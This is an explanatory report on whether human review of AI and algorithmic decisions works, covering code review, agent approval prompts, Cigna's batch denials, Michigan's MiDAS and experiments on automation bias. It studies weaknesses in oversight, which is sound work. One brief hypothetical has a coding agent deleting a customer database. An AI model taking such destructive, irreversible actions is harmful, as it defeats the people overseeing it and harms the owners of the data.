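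He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is fairly good evidence against the worst fears. But a company undoes a change only after somebody notices a problem, and these measures miss security holes and code that becomes harder to maintain. The changes labelled as AI-authored may also have been safer to begin with.

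They advise companies to decide in advance which changes can go through without human review, and to set targets for review as well as for output. The only target this company published was for the number of merged pull requests, which engineers reach sooner if their colleagues approve changes quickly.

### Which programmers get less review

The AI industry's public code shows a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 code repositories from 224 organizations, most of them prominent AI developers. It counted a pull request as reviewed if a person other than its author had formally reviewed it. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without visible signs of AI, the same rate as in early 2024. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs.

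That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much of it. Among contributors it calls "fleet operators", apparently people who direct many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before these tools were in use. Some of them may have had more freedom to merge their own work.

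*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests people produced together with AI closed without explicit review, and two-thirds came from contributors with no ownership of the code they were changing. Projects approved AI-assisted work from people with little ownership faster, and with less scrutiny, than work from core members. This is nearly the reverse of a track record rule like the one described for hospitals, which would give trusted colleagues less review. Purely human work showed the opposite pattern.

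A newcomer with a coding agent can submit a tidy, well-described change that looks like an expert's, so reviewers can no longer rely on clumsy code to tell them when to look closely. AI-generated code may also need more rounds of review than human code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research that found this, although He and colleagues found no such difference at their company.

Reviewers also use AI. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used it to understand pull requests or guide their review. Between 39% and 46% used it to generate review comments that a person then checked, and between 13% and 23% let it comment autonomously. A quarter used it to decide which changes within a pull request to focus on, and 13% to choose between pull requests. In those cases, AI output determines what a person reviews,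 often without a written rule. If the reviewing model misses the same errors as the model that wrote the code, it may not prioritize the faulty lines.

### Who signs off, and who clicks "allow"

Some organizations specify who must approve AI-written code. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that Amazon's retail business, after several outages, had told junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed parts of the report. The Linux kernel project, to which many companies contribute, does not let AI agents add the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies a contribution. A person must review the code, add the line and take responsibility for the contribution.

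The two rules solve different problems. A senior engineer may find a mistake that a junior one missed, but her time is scarce, and doubling the number of changes will use it up quickly. The Linux rule makes somebody answerable without requiring a second person to read anything.

By default, many coding agents ask the user for approval before actions such as deleting a file or installing a program. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of these requests. That could mean nearly all the requests were harmless, or that people had stopped reading them.

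Another Anthropic study found that new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. This works for actions the user can undo, such as an edit to a draft, but stepping in is too late if the agent has already deleted a customer database.

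### How many outputs companies check

Surveys of companies in general give very different impressions, depending on the question. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* asked businesses that use AI how much humans oversee the AI's outputs or decisions. In the first wave, commissioned in early 2025, 84% reported at least some human input or checking.

In July 2024, the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,491 people in 101 countries. It asked those whose organizations used generative AI how much of the content it produces is reviewed by employees before use. Of these, 27% said employees review all of it, and a similar share said employees review 20% or less.

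The two results are compatible because a firm that checks one output in 50 would count as having "at least some" checking in the British survey and would also fall in McKinsey's lowest group. Both surveys rely on what managers believe, which the ICO found to be a poor guide among British employers. Both also predate much of the recent growth in agents, so they are weak evidence of current practice.

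A newer survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, drew responses from 196 firms, 105 of which answered the detailed questions on agents. The figures below come from DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Firms could report more than one kind of use.

| What the agents may do | Share of the 105 firms |
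|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with some autonomy, but need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

More than twice as many firms rely on predefined rules as on a person's approval of certain actions. So even if few firms give agents broad autonomy, the others may still let agents act without a person approving each action. If a rule lets an agent correct addresses but not bank details, for example, a person may have reviewed the rule once without reviewing any of the corrections.

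Firms are more careful with money. No more than 9% used agents, or expected to within a year, for executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report relayed by *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A mistaken trade can cost the bank millions within seconds, so the bank has its own financial reason to require review.

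### Why financial regulators doubt case-by-case review

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, consider checking outputs one at a time an inadequate control for generative AI. They want firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process in which they use AI, as firms would have done before AI.

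Banks and insurers had made a similar point at three roundtables that the Bank of England (2026) held with them in late 2025. Participants said that AI agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a whole system can do. They also doubted that a bank could keep validating models by tracing how inputs lead to outputs. These firms have an interest in cheaper oversight, but reviewing every step can be impractical. If an agent takes 40 small steps to settle a customer's query, approving each one may take a person longer than handling the query alone.

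Some errors also don't show up in any single output. Suppose a bank's AI writes 3,000 letters to mortgage customers using last month's interest rate. Each letter is clear and has the right name on it, so a reviewer who reads them one by one may approve them all. Someone responsible for the process would test whether the rate table updates on time. The 凤凰网 article describes a Wharton School simulation in which trading programs that never communicated came to manipulate prices by reacting to one another. A trader who reviewed each order might have found them all reasonable.

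Process controls have the opposite gap. A manager accountable for a lending system with a 1% error rate may be doing her job well, but she won't open the file of an applicant who changed banks three months ago. That applicant still needs someone who can look at her pay slips. Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs' AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) reports that the European Banking Authority has been meeting national supervisors to ensure that bankers adequately oversee work that AI increasingly handles, including repetitive back-office tasks.

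Many British firms also lack the controls that would have to replace case-by-case review. In the Bank of England's survey, 94% of the firms that answered in full had a company-wide AI policy or similar standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews of their systems. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms considered highly material. Only 24% of firms said they understood such third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. At a bank in that position, the executive accountable for the process would have trouble finding out whether it works.

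## What records show reviewers doing

Decision logs, leaked spreadsheets, court files and field trials sometimes show whether the people named as reviewers catch mistakes, which policies and surveys can't show. The override rate is the easiest figure for organizations to take from their own logs, but it is also easy to misread.

### How to read an override rate

Suppose an AI system decides 10,000 cases and gets 400 wrong, and reviewers change 60 of its outputs. The override rate is 0.6%. The reviewers caught at most 60 of the 400 errors, or 15%, so at least 340 errors took effect. If 20 of the 60 changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one, the reviewers corrected only 40 errors and added 20, so 380 people got a wrong decision.

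The highest possible catch rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of errors, capped at 100%, so the same override rate can result from excellent or useless review.

| Errors in 10,000 outputs | Overrides | Largest share of errors that reviewers can have caught |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 100% |
| 400 | 60 | 15% |
| 2,000 | 60 | 3% |
| 400 | 1,000 | 100%, but at least 600 of the changed outputs were right |

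A low override rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping unless the investigator also knows the AI's error rate. Even then, the investigator needs to know how long the reviewer spent on each case and which documents she opened, because she may have read the file carefully and agreed with a wrong answer.

An organization can estimate its error rate by having qualified people decide a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's output. Most of the organizations described below published no such estimate.

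### Signing denials in batches

The best-known evidence of nominal review is how fast reviewers work. Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, checks bills for some routine tests with a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the test necessary. If it is, Cigna pays, and if not, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who signs the denial.

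In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal documents about PxDx. The documents showed that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed.

Former Cigna employees told ProPublica that the company's doctors signed denials in batches without seeing patients' records. One former doctor said signing 50 took ten seconds. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

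One of the denied claims was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would have needed a test to document one. Seven months after the blood test, an independent doctor read van Terheyden's medical record and found the test justified.

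Until Cigna introduced PxDx, a nurse and a doctor reviewed a claim before the company denied it. Former executives said this could cost a few hundred dollars, so it made more sense to pay for cheap tests. The cost of human review had therefore protected patients with small claims, and signing denials in batches removed that protection. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It estimated in a presentation that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. In another document, it estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

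Cigna disputes this account of PxDx, describing the software as simple code matching, with no AI, for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It says 94% of the claims are paid automatically, patients have already had the treatment, and most owe nothing extra after a denial. A clinic that used the wrong code can resubmit the claim. If the 300,000 denials were the remaining 6%, the software handled about 5 million claims in those two months and approved 4.7 million.

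Patients have sued Cigna in California. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says that medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

Even if the true average were ten times higher, 12 seconds would be too short to read a patient's file, and Cigna doesn't list the file among the things its doctors looked at. The documents are good evidence that doctors didn't examine individual patients' circumstances, but they don't show how many denials were wrong. If a policy clearly excludes a test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor who spent six minutes on the claim would have denied it too. Appeals can't settle the matter if only one patient in 20 appeals. To find out how many denials were wrong, someone would have to read the medical records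 for a random sample of them.

The lawsuit may produce better evidence. In 2025 the judge dismissed the plaintiffs' main claim for benefits but let some of them pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) links that decision to Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed 29 October for the plaintiffs' request to represent a wider class, and an earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027.

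### Overrides that leave no trace

Staff at the Polish job centres mentioned at the start rarely overrode the algorithm. The usual figure is that they changed about 0.58% of the profiles it assigned.

A job seeker's profile affected what support they could apply for. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) explains that the system used 24 pieces of information, such as age, disability and time out of work, and gave each a score from 0 to 8. The total score put 2% of unemployed people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. People in the third profile could apply for only a very limited set.

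The 0.58% doesn't show what share of the errors staff caught, because nobody knows how many profiles were wrong. If one in ten was wrong, staff caught at most 5.8% of the errors. There are reasons to expect many errors. In *Are the algorithms misleading?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) concluded that the algorithm failed basic methodological standards. The data on unemployed people were unreliable, and the designers had fitted the formula to their assumptions instead of to the results of analysis.

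The staff knew about these problems. In an official evaluation cited in GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), 44% said the tool was useless in their daily work. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to study why staff who were critical of the algorithm were still reluctant to override it. They attribute this partly to policy and to how the job centres were run, which fits the EDPS's account of heavy workloads and managers who discouraged overrides.

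They also found that staff worked around the system without openly correcting it. Staff could do this because they chose the answers during a computer-based interview. One question, about the main obstacle to finding work, had 22 fixed answers. A clerk who thought a client belonged in the second profile could presumably pick answers that led there. The log would then show an unchanged automatic profile, although the clerk had largely determined it. HIIG reports that some clerks adjusted profiles to clients' expectations, while many others treated the computer as the final decision-maker.

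So the override rate understates how much influence staff had. They rarely used the official procedure for disagreeing, but they didn't necessarily accept the other 99.42% of profiles without thought. Workarounds are still a poor substitute for overrides, because they help only clients whose clerk is willing to adjust the answers, and they hide the algorithm's mistakes from the people who could fix it.

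The government had introduced profiling to cut costs and tailor support to individuals. According to HIIG, the government later acknowledged some problems and planned changes. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled the law behind the system unconstitutional, and the government stopped using the system in 2019.

### Two reviewers at Uber

Uber's rules for closing drivers' accounts seemed stronger. Several drivers, most of them from the UK, lost their accounts after Uber's systems flagged them for fraud. They sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its international headquarters, arguing that the decisions were solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. Uber replied that two members of a specialist team had to agree before it closed an account, and a lower court accepted this in 2021.

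In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, finding that Uber had not shown that human involvement was much more than symbolic. A rule that two people must agree doesn't prove that either examined the evidence, and Uber had not explained what qualifications or knowledge the employees had. There was also no sign that any of them had spoken to the drivers before the decision.

Uber said it was disappointed. It maintained that humans had made the decisions, and pointed out that the ruling concerned only a few drivers whose accounts the company had closed between 2018 and 2020.

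The court judged what Uber could prove about a handful of cases. It didn't calculate how often reviewers rejected a fraud flag or find that the drivers were innocent. Uber's reviewers might have checked the cases carefully and left no evidence of it, but an organization that relies on human review to stay outside Article 22 needs that evidence.

### Errors with and without a person in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency later produced a count of errors, which the other cases lack. In October 2013 it began using a system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. Like Cigna's software, MiDAS followed fixed rules. One of its methods spread a worker's earnings evenly over the 13 weeks of a quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in five weeks, lost her job and then lawfully claimed benefits would appear to have earned $500 in every week of her claim.

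The system sent suspects a questionnaire and could automatically find them guilty of fraud if they didn't reply in time. The state could then demand the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. The agency later re-examined 62,784 fraud findings from 2013 to 2015.

| Who made the finding | Findings | Share that were wrong | Approximate number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
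| MiDAS with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

An earlier review of part of the fully automated group had found an even higher error rate, 93%.

Human involvement may not be why the error rate was half as high in one group, because the agency didn't assign cases to the two groups at random. Claimants who answered the questionnaire, for instance, may have been more likely to have a person look at their case, and those cases may have differed in other ways. The review also covered only findings of fraud, so it left out suspicious claims that an employee looked at and cleared. The figures therefore understate what employees achieved.

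The second row is still alarming, because about 9,900 wrong accusations went out after a person had handled at least part of the case. "Some human involvement" covers anything from a full investigation to a minor step, and the totals don't separate them. An agency that reported only how many cases a person had handled would have missed these errors.

The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and later refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people it had wrongly accused.

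### When the score was wrong

The evidence from child protection is more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare hotline workers decide whether to "screen in" a report, which means a social worker investigates the family. Since August 2016, a tool has used administrative records to give most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child will be removed from home is 18 or higher, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to screen it in.

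Some time after the launch, the county discovered that some database queries were wrongly returning zeros, which made the tool show some workers scores that were too high or too low. The county told researchers about the fault. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores to identify the wrong ones and see what workers had done with them. Their data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

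Workers screened in 66% of all reports with a mandatory label from the tool and overrode the label on the rest, even though each override needed approval. When the label was wrong, they overrode it more often, but the difference was fairly small, and they still screened in 57% of those reports.

Workers did better with scores that were too low. Among reports that showed a score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. Reports that should have had a mandatory label were about equally likely to lead to an investigation whatever the displayed score, even when it was more than 12 points too low. The later investigations supported these decisions. Among the families it investigated with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with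 15% of the others.

The workers' decisions changed when the county introduced the tool, so they were not simply ignoring it. They continued to investigate around 45% of reports overall, but the share they investigated among reports that qualified for a mandatory label rose from 58% to 71%. They seem to have used the score as one piece of evidence and given it less weight when it conflicted with the call or the family's records.

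The study's result is less general than it sounds because most of the errors were small, and because "correct" means the score the model should have produced, which isn't necessarily the child's true risk. A worker who investigated a family after seeing a wrong label may have had good reason to.

The workers' good judgment in individual cases also didn't get the tool fixed quickly. They saw only the score, so they couldn't easily notice that some of the tool's inputs were zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing these inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged workers from checking the original records.

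### What a score adds to a discussion

Two Colorado studies examined similar tools used in meetings where teams of social workers discuss each report. Researchers at the Centre for Social Data Analytics developed both tools, which also score children from 1 to 20.

Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) ran a randomized trial with 4,681 children. Teams could look at a tool's score for some families but not others. Using the tool was voluntary, and the team always made the decision. Teams looked at the score in at least 73% of decisions where it was available.

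Children in the group with scores later had 29% fewer hospitalizations for injuries. The drop was six percentage points, which implies a fall from about 21% to 15%. The teams chose better which families to investigate, without investigating more overall. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income also shrank by about half.

This is strong evidence that a score can help experts who are free to disagree with it, but weaker evidence about the value of human review, because the trial compared people who had the tool with people who didn't. Measuring that value directly would require a third group in which the algorithm decided alone, which an agency could hardly justify when children are at risk. Grimon and Mills instead estimated the best result the algorithm could have achieved alone. Teams with the tool appeared to do at least as well, but the estimate is imprecise.

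The social workers also identified children with high scores who later came to little harm, so a rule forcing them to investigate everyone above a threshold probably would not have helped.

The teams didn't simply follow the score, but their notes suggest that it helped by changing what they paid attention to. Because the score already summarized the family's history, they spent less effort looking through old records and more on the new allegation, who had custody and every child in the report.

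For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed recordings of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which teams discussed 207 reports. Teams spent an average of about 12 minutes on each report, including three on the family's history, four and a half on the new allegation and almost three on their first discussion. Only some teams had access to the risk score, and they were supposed to open it after their first discussion.

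By then most of them had made up their minds. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse because important information was missing. After seeing a score of 16, a team member argued that nobody could rule out abuse, and the team changed its decision.

Social workers mostly accepted scores that matched their own judgment and found reasons to dismiss those that didn't. They said, for example, that the tool gave too much weight to old incidents or to a parent's drinking. They often had a point, because the score didn't use anything from the current report. But they never questioned a score that supported their decision, even though it had the same weaknesses. They found mid-range scores useless.

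This is the opposite of rubber-stamping, but it isn't necessarily good review, because a team that dismisses every unwelcome score will also dismiss correct ones. The study didn't follow what happened to the children, so it can't show whether the teams were right. It also covers one county soon after the tool was introduced, and the social workers knew researchers were recording them.

The two Colorado studies can be reconciled, because a score can improve decisions by directing people's attention even if it doesn't persuade anyone to adopt its conclusion. In Douglas County, the score appeared after most of the discussion was over, so it had less chance to direct attention. Showing the score late protects people's independent judgment, but they lose some of the help the tool could give them.

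### What separates the two groups

The table compares the working conditions in the cases where enough is known about them.

| Reviewers | Time per case | Information beyond the output | Authority | Cost of disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna doctors | 1.2 seconds on average, which Cigna disputes | Billing codes and the coverage policy, but no patient file, according to former staff | Could approve a denial or not, according to Cigna | Slower work, with a monthly scorecard on speed |
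| Polish job-centre staff | Limited by heavy workloads | An interview with the job seeker | Formal power to change the profile | Some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides |
| Uber's fraud team | Unknown | No sign that they spoke to the drivers | Two employees had to agree, according to Uber | Unknown |
| Allegheny call workers | Enough to check the records | The call and the family's original records | Could decide against the score | A supervisor's approval for the highest scores |
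| Colorado teams | About 12 minutes in Douglas County | The report, the family's history and colleagues' views | Full power to decide | No formal cost, although one team worried that a supervisor would reverse it |

Formal authority doesn't explain the difference, because reviewers in every row had some. Information isn't enough by itself either. Polish staff met job seekers in person and could learn things the algorithm didn't know, but many still left its result unchanged. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, argues that research has concentrated on mental limitations and neglected such working conditions. It groups the influences on staff into those relating to policy, the organization, professionalism and technology.

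A small obstacle to disagreeing seems tolerable if the other conditions are good. Allegheny's workers had to ask a supervisor before overriding a mandatory label, and they still overrode a third of these labels. Asking a supervisor who discusses the case and often agrees is very different from working under a manager who doesn't want any overrides.

The two groups also differ in whether the software's result or the person's judgment comes first. At Cigna and Uber, software picked out a claim or a driver and a person confirmed the result. In child protection, workers had to form a view of the family anyway, and the score gave them extra information. Many of Allegheny's workers had also made these decisions for years before the tool was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired since then will be as good at spotting its mistakes.

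These few cases differ in too many ways to show which condition matters most. They also became public in different ways. Allegheny County disclosed its own fault, but journalists and plaintiffs look for reviews that failed. Researchers need an agency's permission to study its staff, and agencies that expect embarrassing results are less likely to give it. The published cases therefore probably vary more in the quality of their reviews than organizations in general do.

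Good conditions for reviewers are also expensive. If Cigna's doctors had spent as long on each denial as the teams in Douglas County spent on each report, the 300,000 denials would have taken 60,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for 200 doctors. Cigna would probably have gone back to paying these bills of a few hundred dollars rather than hire 200 doctors to refuse them.

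## Why reviewers miss errors, and what has been tested to help

In experiments, researchers can change one condition at a time, which they can't do with the records of Cigna's doctors and Allegheny's call workers. The researchers also know which AI outputs are wrong, so they can count how many errors reviewers miss.

### How a reliable system weakens its reviewers

Research on this problem began with pilots and plant operators. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, including watching the machine and taking over when it fails. People are poor at watching for rare events, and they lose skills they seldom use.

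People pay less attention to a machine that seems to work. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while software watched for faults. The software caught the same share of faults throughout for some participants, while for others the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant software were much worse at spotting the faults it missed. When watching for faults was their only task, people did well with either version. An employer that adds reviewing AI output to an already busy job therefore recreates the conditions in which people missed the most faults.

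*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* lists similar conditions in medicine. Clinicians are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they are handling several tasks at once, or when they are near the end of a shift. They are reportedly most inclined to accept the system's advice when it classifies a case as normal.

Rare errors are also harder to see, even for someone who is trying. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

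A trigger can help reviewers notice errors if many of the cases it sends them are wrong. In the earlier example of the insurer, 60% of the requests that reached clinicians were software errors, so the clinicians would stay used to finding them. A rule that sends every loan above €50,000 to a person doesn't have this effect. If the system is wrong on 1% of large loans, the reviewer will see 99 sound recommendations for every bad one, and the most expensive errors will be in the queue where people are least likely to notice them.

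People also anchor on a displayed answer, starting from it and adjusting too little. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task, with or without an automated aid. Students with the aid more often missed events that it failed to announce (errors of omission). Many also followed its wrong instructions even though reliable instruments contradicted them (errors of commission).

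Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on complacency and automation bias in 2010 and concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. They found both problems in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice didn't cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

Bainbridge's point that unused skills decline takes longer to test. *The digital scalpel* likens surgeons who use AI to pilots who rely on autopilots and lose some of their ability to fly by hand. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found a possible case of this decline in Polish colonoscopy centres. After the centres introduced AI, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in about 22% of examinations, down from 28% before. The patients or the workload may also have changed, so the drop suggests a loss of skill but doesn't prove it.

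Skill loss is a particular risk when software handles all the easy cases. A new loan officer who sees only unusual income histories never learns what an ordinary one looks like, and she needs that knowledge to judge the unusual ones. Organizations that divide cases this way should probably send reviewers some ordinary files as well.

### When researchers made the advice wrong

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors notice that an AI system is failing. The 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them all physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. In fact, they had set its advice to be right for 90% of the first ten recordings,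 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the sound and its picture on the screen also came from different recordings, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell along with the AI's, from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of them had to answer before seeing the advice, and the accuracy of those first answers didn't decline, so the recordings hadn't become noticeably harder. Participants were changing right answers to wrong ones after seeing the advice. They also lost confidence in their own judgment faster than they lost trust in the AI.

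Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 did. Real failures are usually less abrupt, which would make them harder to notice, although doctors normally have more information about a patient than one sound. A rule that sends reviewers only a few cases gives them even less chance to see a pattern. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers monitor results across many patients, since busy doctors can't do this themselves.

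*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports another trial, of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. In the summer of 2025, they diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

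Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning, after statistical adjustment. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it shows that wrong advice can still mislead doctors who took the course, but not whether the course helped.

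Both results are consistent with an earlier mammography study, which *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion and gave them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Right answers with mostly or wholly correct advice | Right answers with wrong advice |
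|---|---|---|---|
| Heart sounds | Physicians and final-year students | 81% | 58% |
| Written cases | Doctors with AI training | 90.5% | 76.1%, with wrong advice in half the cases |
| Mammograms | Least experienced radiologists | 80% | 20% |
| Mammograms | Most experienced radiologists | 82% | 46% |

The rows aren't directly comparable. Guessing would classify half of the heart sounds correctly, so 58% is close to chance, whereas the mammogram scale had more than two categories. If the whole gap in the written cases came from the three with wrong advice, doctors' accuracy on those three was about 29 points lower.

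Experience clearly helped the radiologists, but even the most experienced were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. Organizations that send rare or dangerous cases to "a qualified person" should therefore specify how much experience that person needs.

Other trials found much less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists examined samples with and without AI assistance. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted observations, and in 12 of those 120, a pathologist adopted its mistake and did worse than without it. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported clinically significant false statements in 6.5% of a model's responses. Doctors overseeing the model usually spotted these, and the doctors and model together made fewer errors overall.

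These doctors could check much of what the AI produced against a slide or a test report. That may explain part of the difference, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify. For example, a prediction that a patient will relapse within two years is harder to verify than a missing test result. If that evidence is right, a rule that sends people only the hard cases gives them the ones where they are most likely to defer.

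### Biased recommendations in hiring and lending

Some errors, such as racial bias, can be visible only as a pattern across many files. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues at the University of Washington had more than 500 people choose among equally qualified job candidates of different races. Without recommendations from a simulated AI, or with unbiased ones, people chose candidates of each race at similar rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, people favoured that group in up to 90% of their choices.

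*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a larger experiment with professionals, run by the European Commission's research centre. In it, 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Germany and Italy chose between applicants for jobs or loans. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well.

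Some professionals decided without AI. Others saw grades from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the professionals who had an AI which kind it was, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. People followed the two systems equally often.

The professionals didn't follow either AI very closely. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Even this weak influence changed who lost out, because professionals deciding alone favoured women, while those with the generic AI favoured men. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality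 bias, partly because people overrode it to suit their own preferences.

People in the Washington study may have followed the recommendation so much more often because the candidates were equally qualified and little else distinguished them. In both studies, the AI's bias affected the result even though a person made the final choice. A high-stakes rule for hiring therefore needs someone to compare outcomes across many applicants, in addition to anyone who reads individual files. In follow-up interviews, the European professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

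### Whether people and AI do better together

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people without it, but slightly worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform the better of the two when people were better at the task, and to underperform it when the AI was better. It also did worse on decisions than on creating things such as text, although fewer experiments covered creative work.

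The experiments in that analysis appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, before most research on current language models. Newer trials show larger benefits for doctors, but they don't overturn the main result. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave doctors their usual resources with or without GPT-4. The 50 doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and GPT-4 alone scored higher than either group, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), AI assistance raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. In another 2026 trial, by Everett and colleagues, AI also improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors with AI didn't clearly beat AI alone, according to *AI Consilium* (2026).

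In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but made no difference to specialists. A hospital that already sends these cases to a specialist might therefore gain nothing by showing her the AI's answer first, and would expose her to its mistakes.

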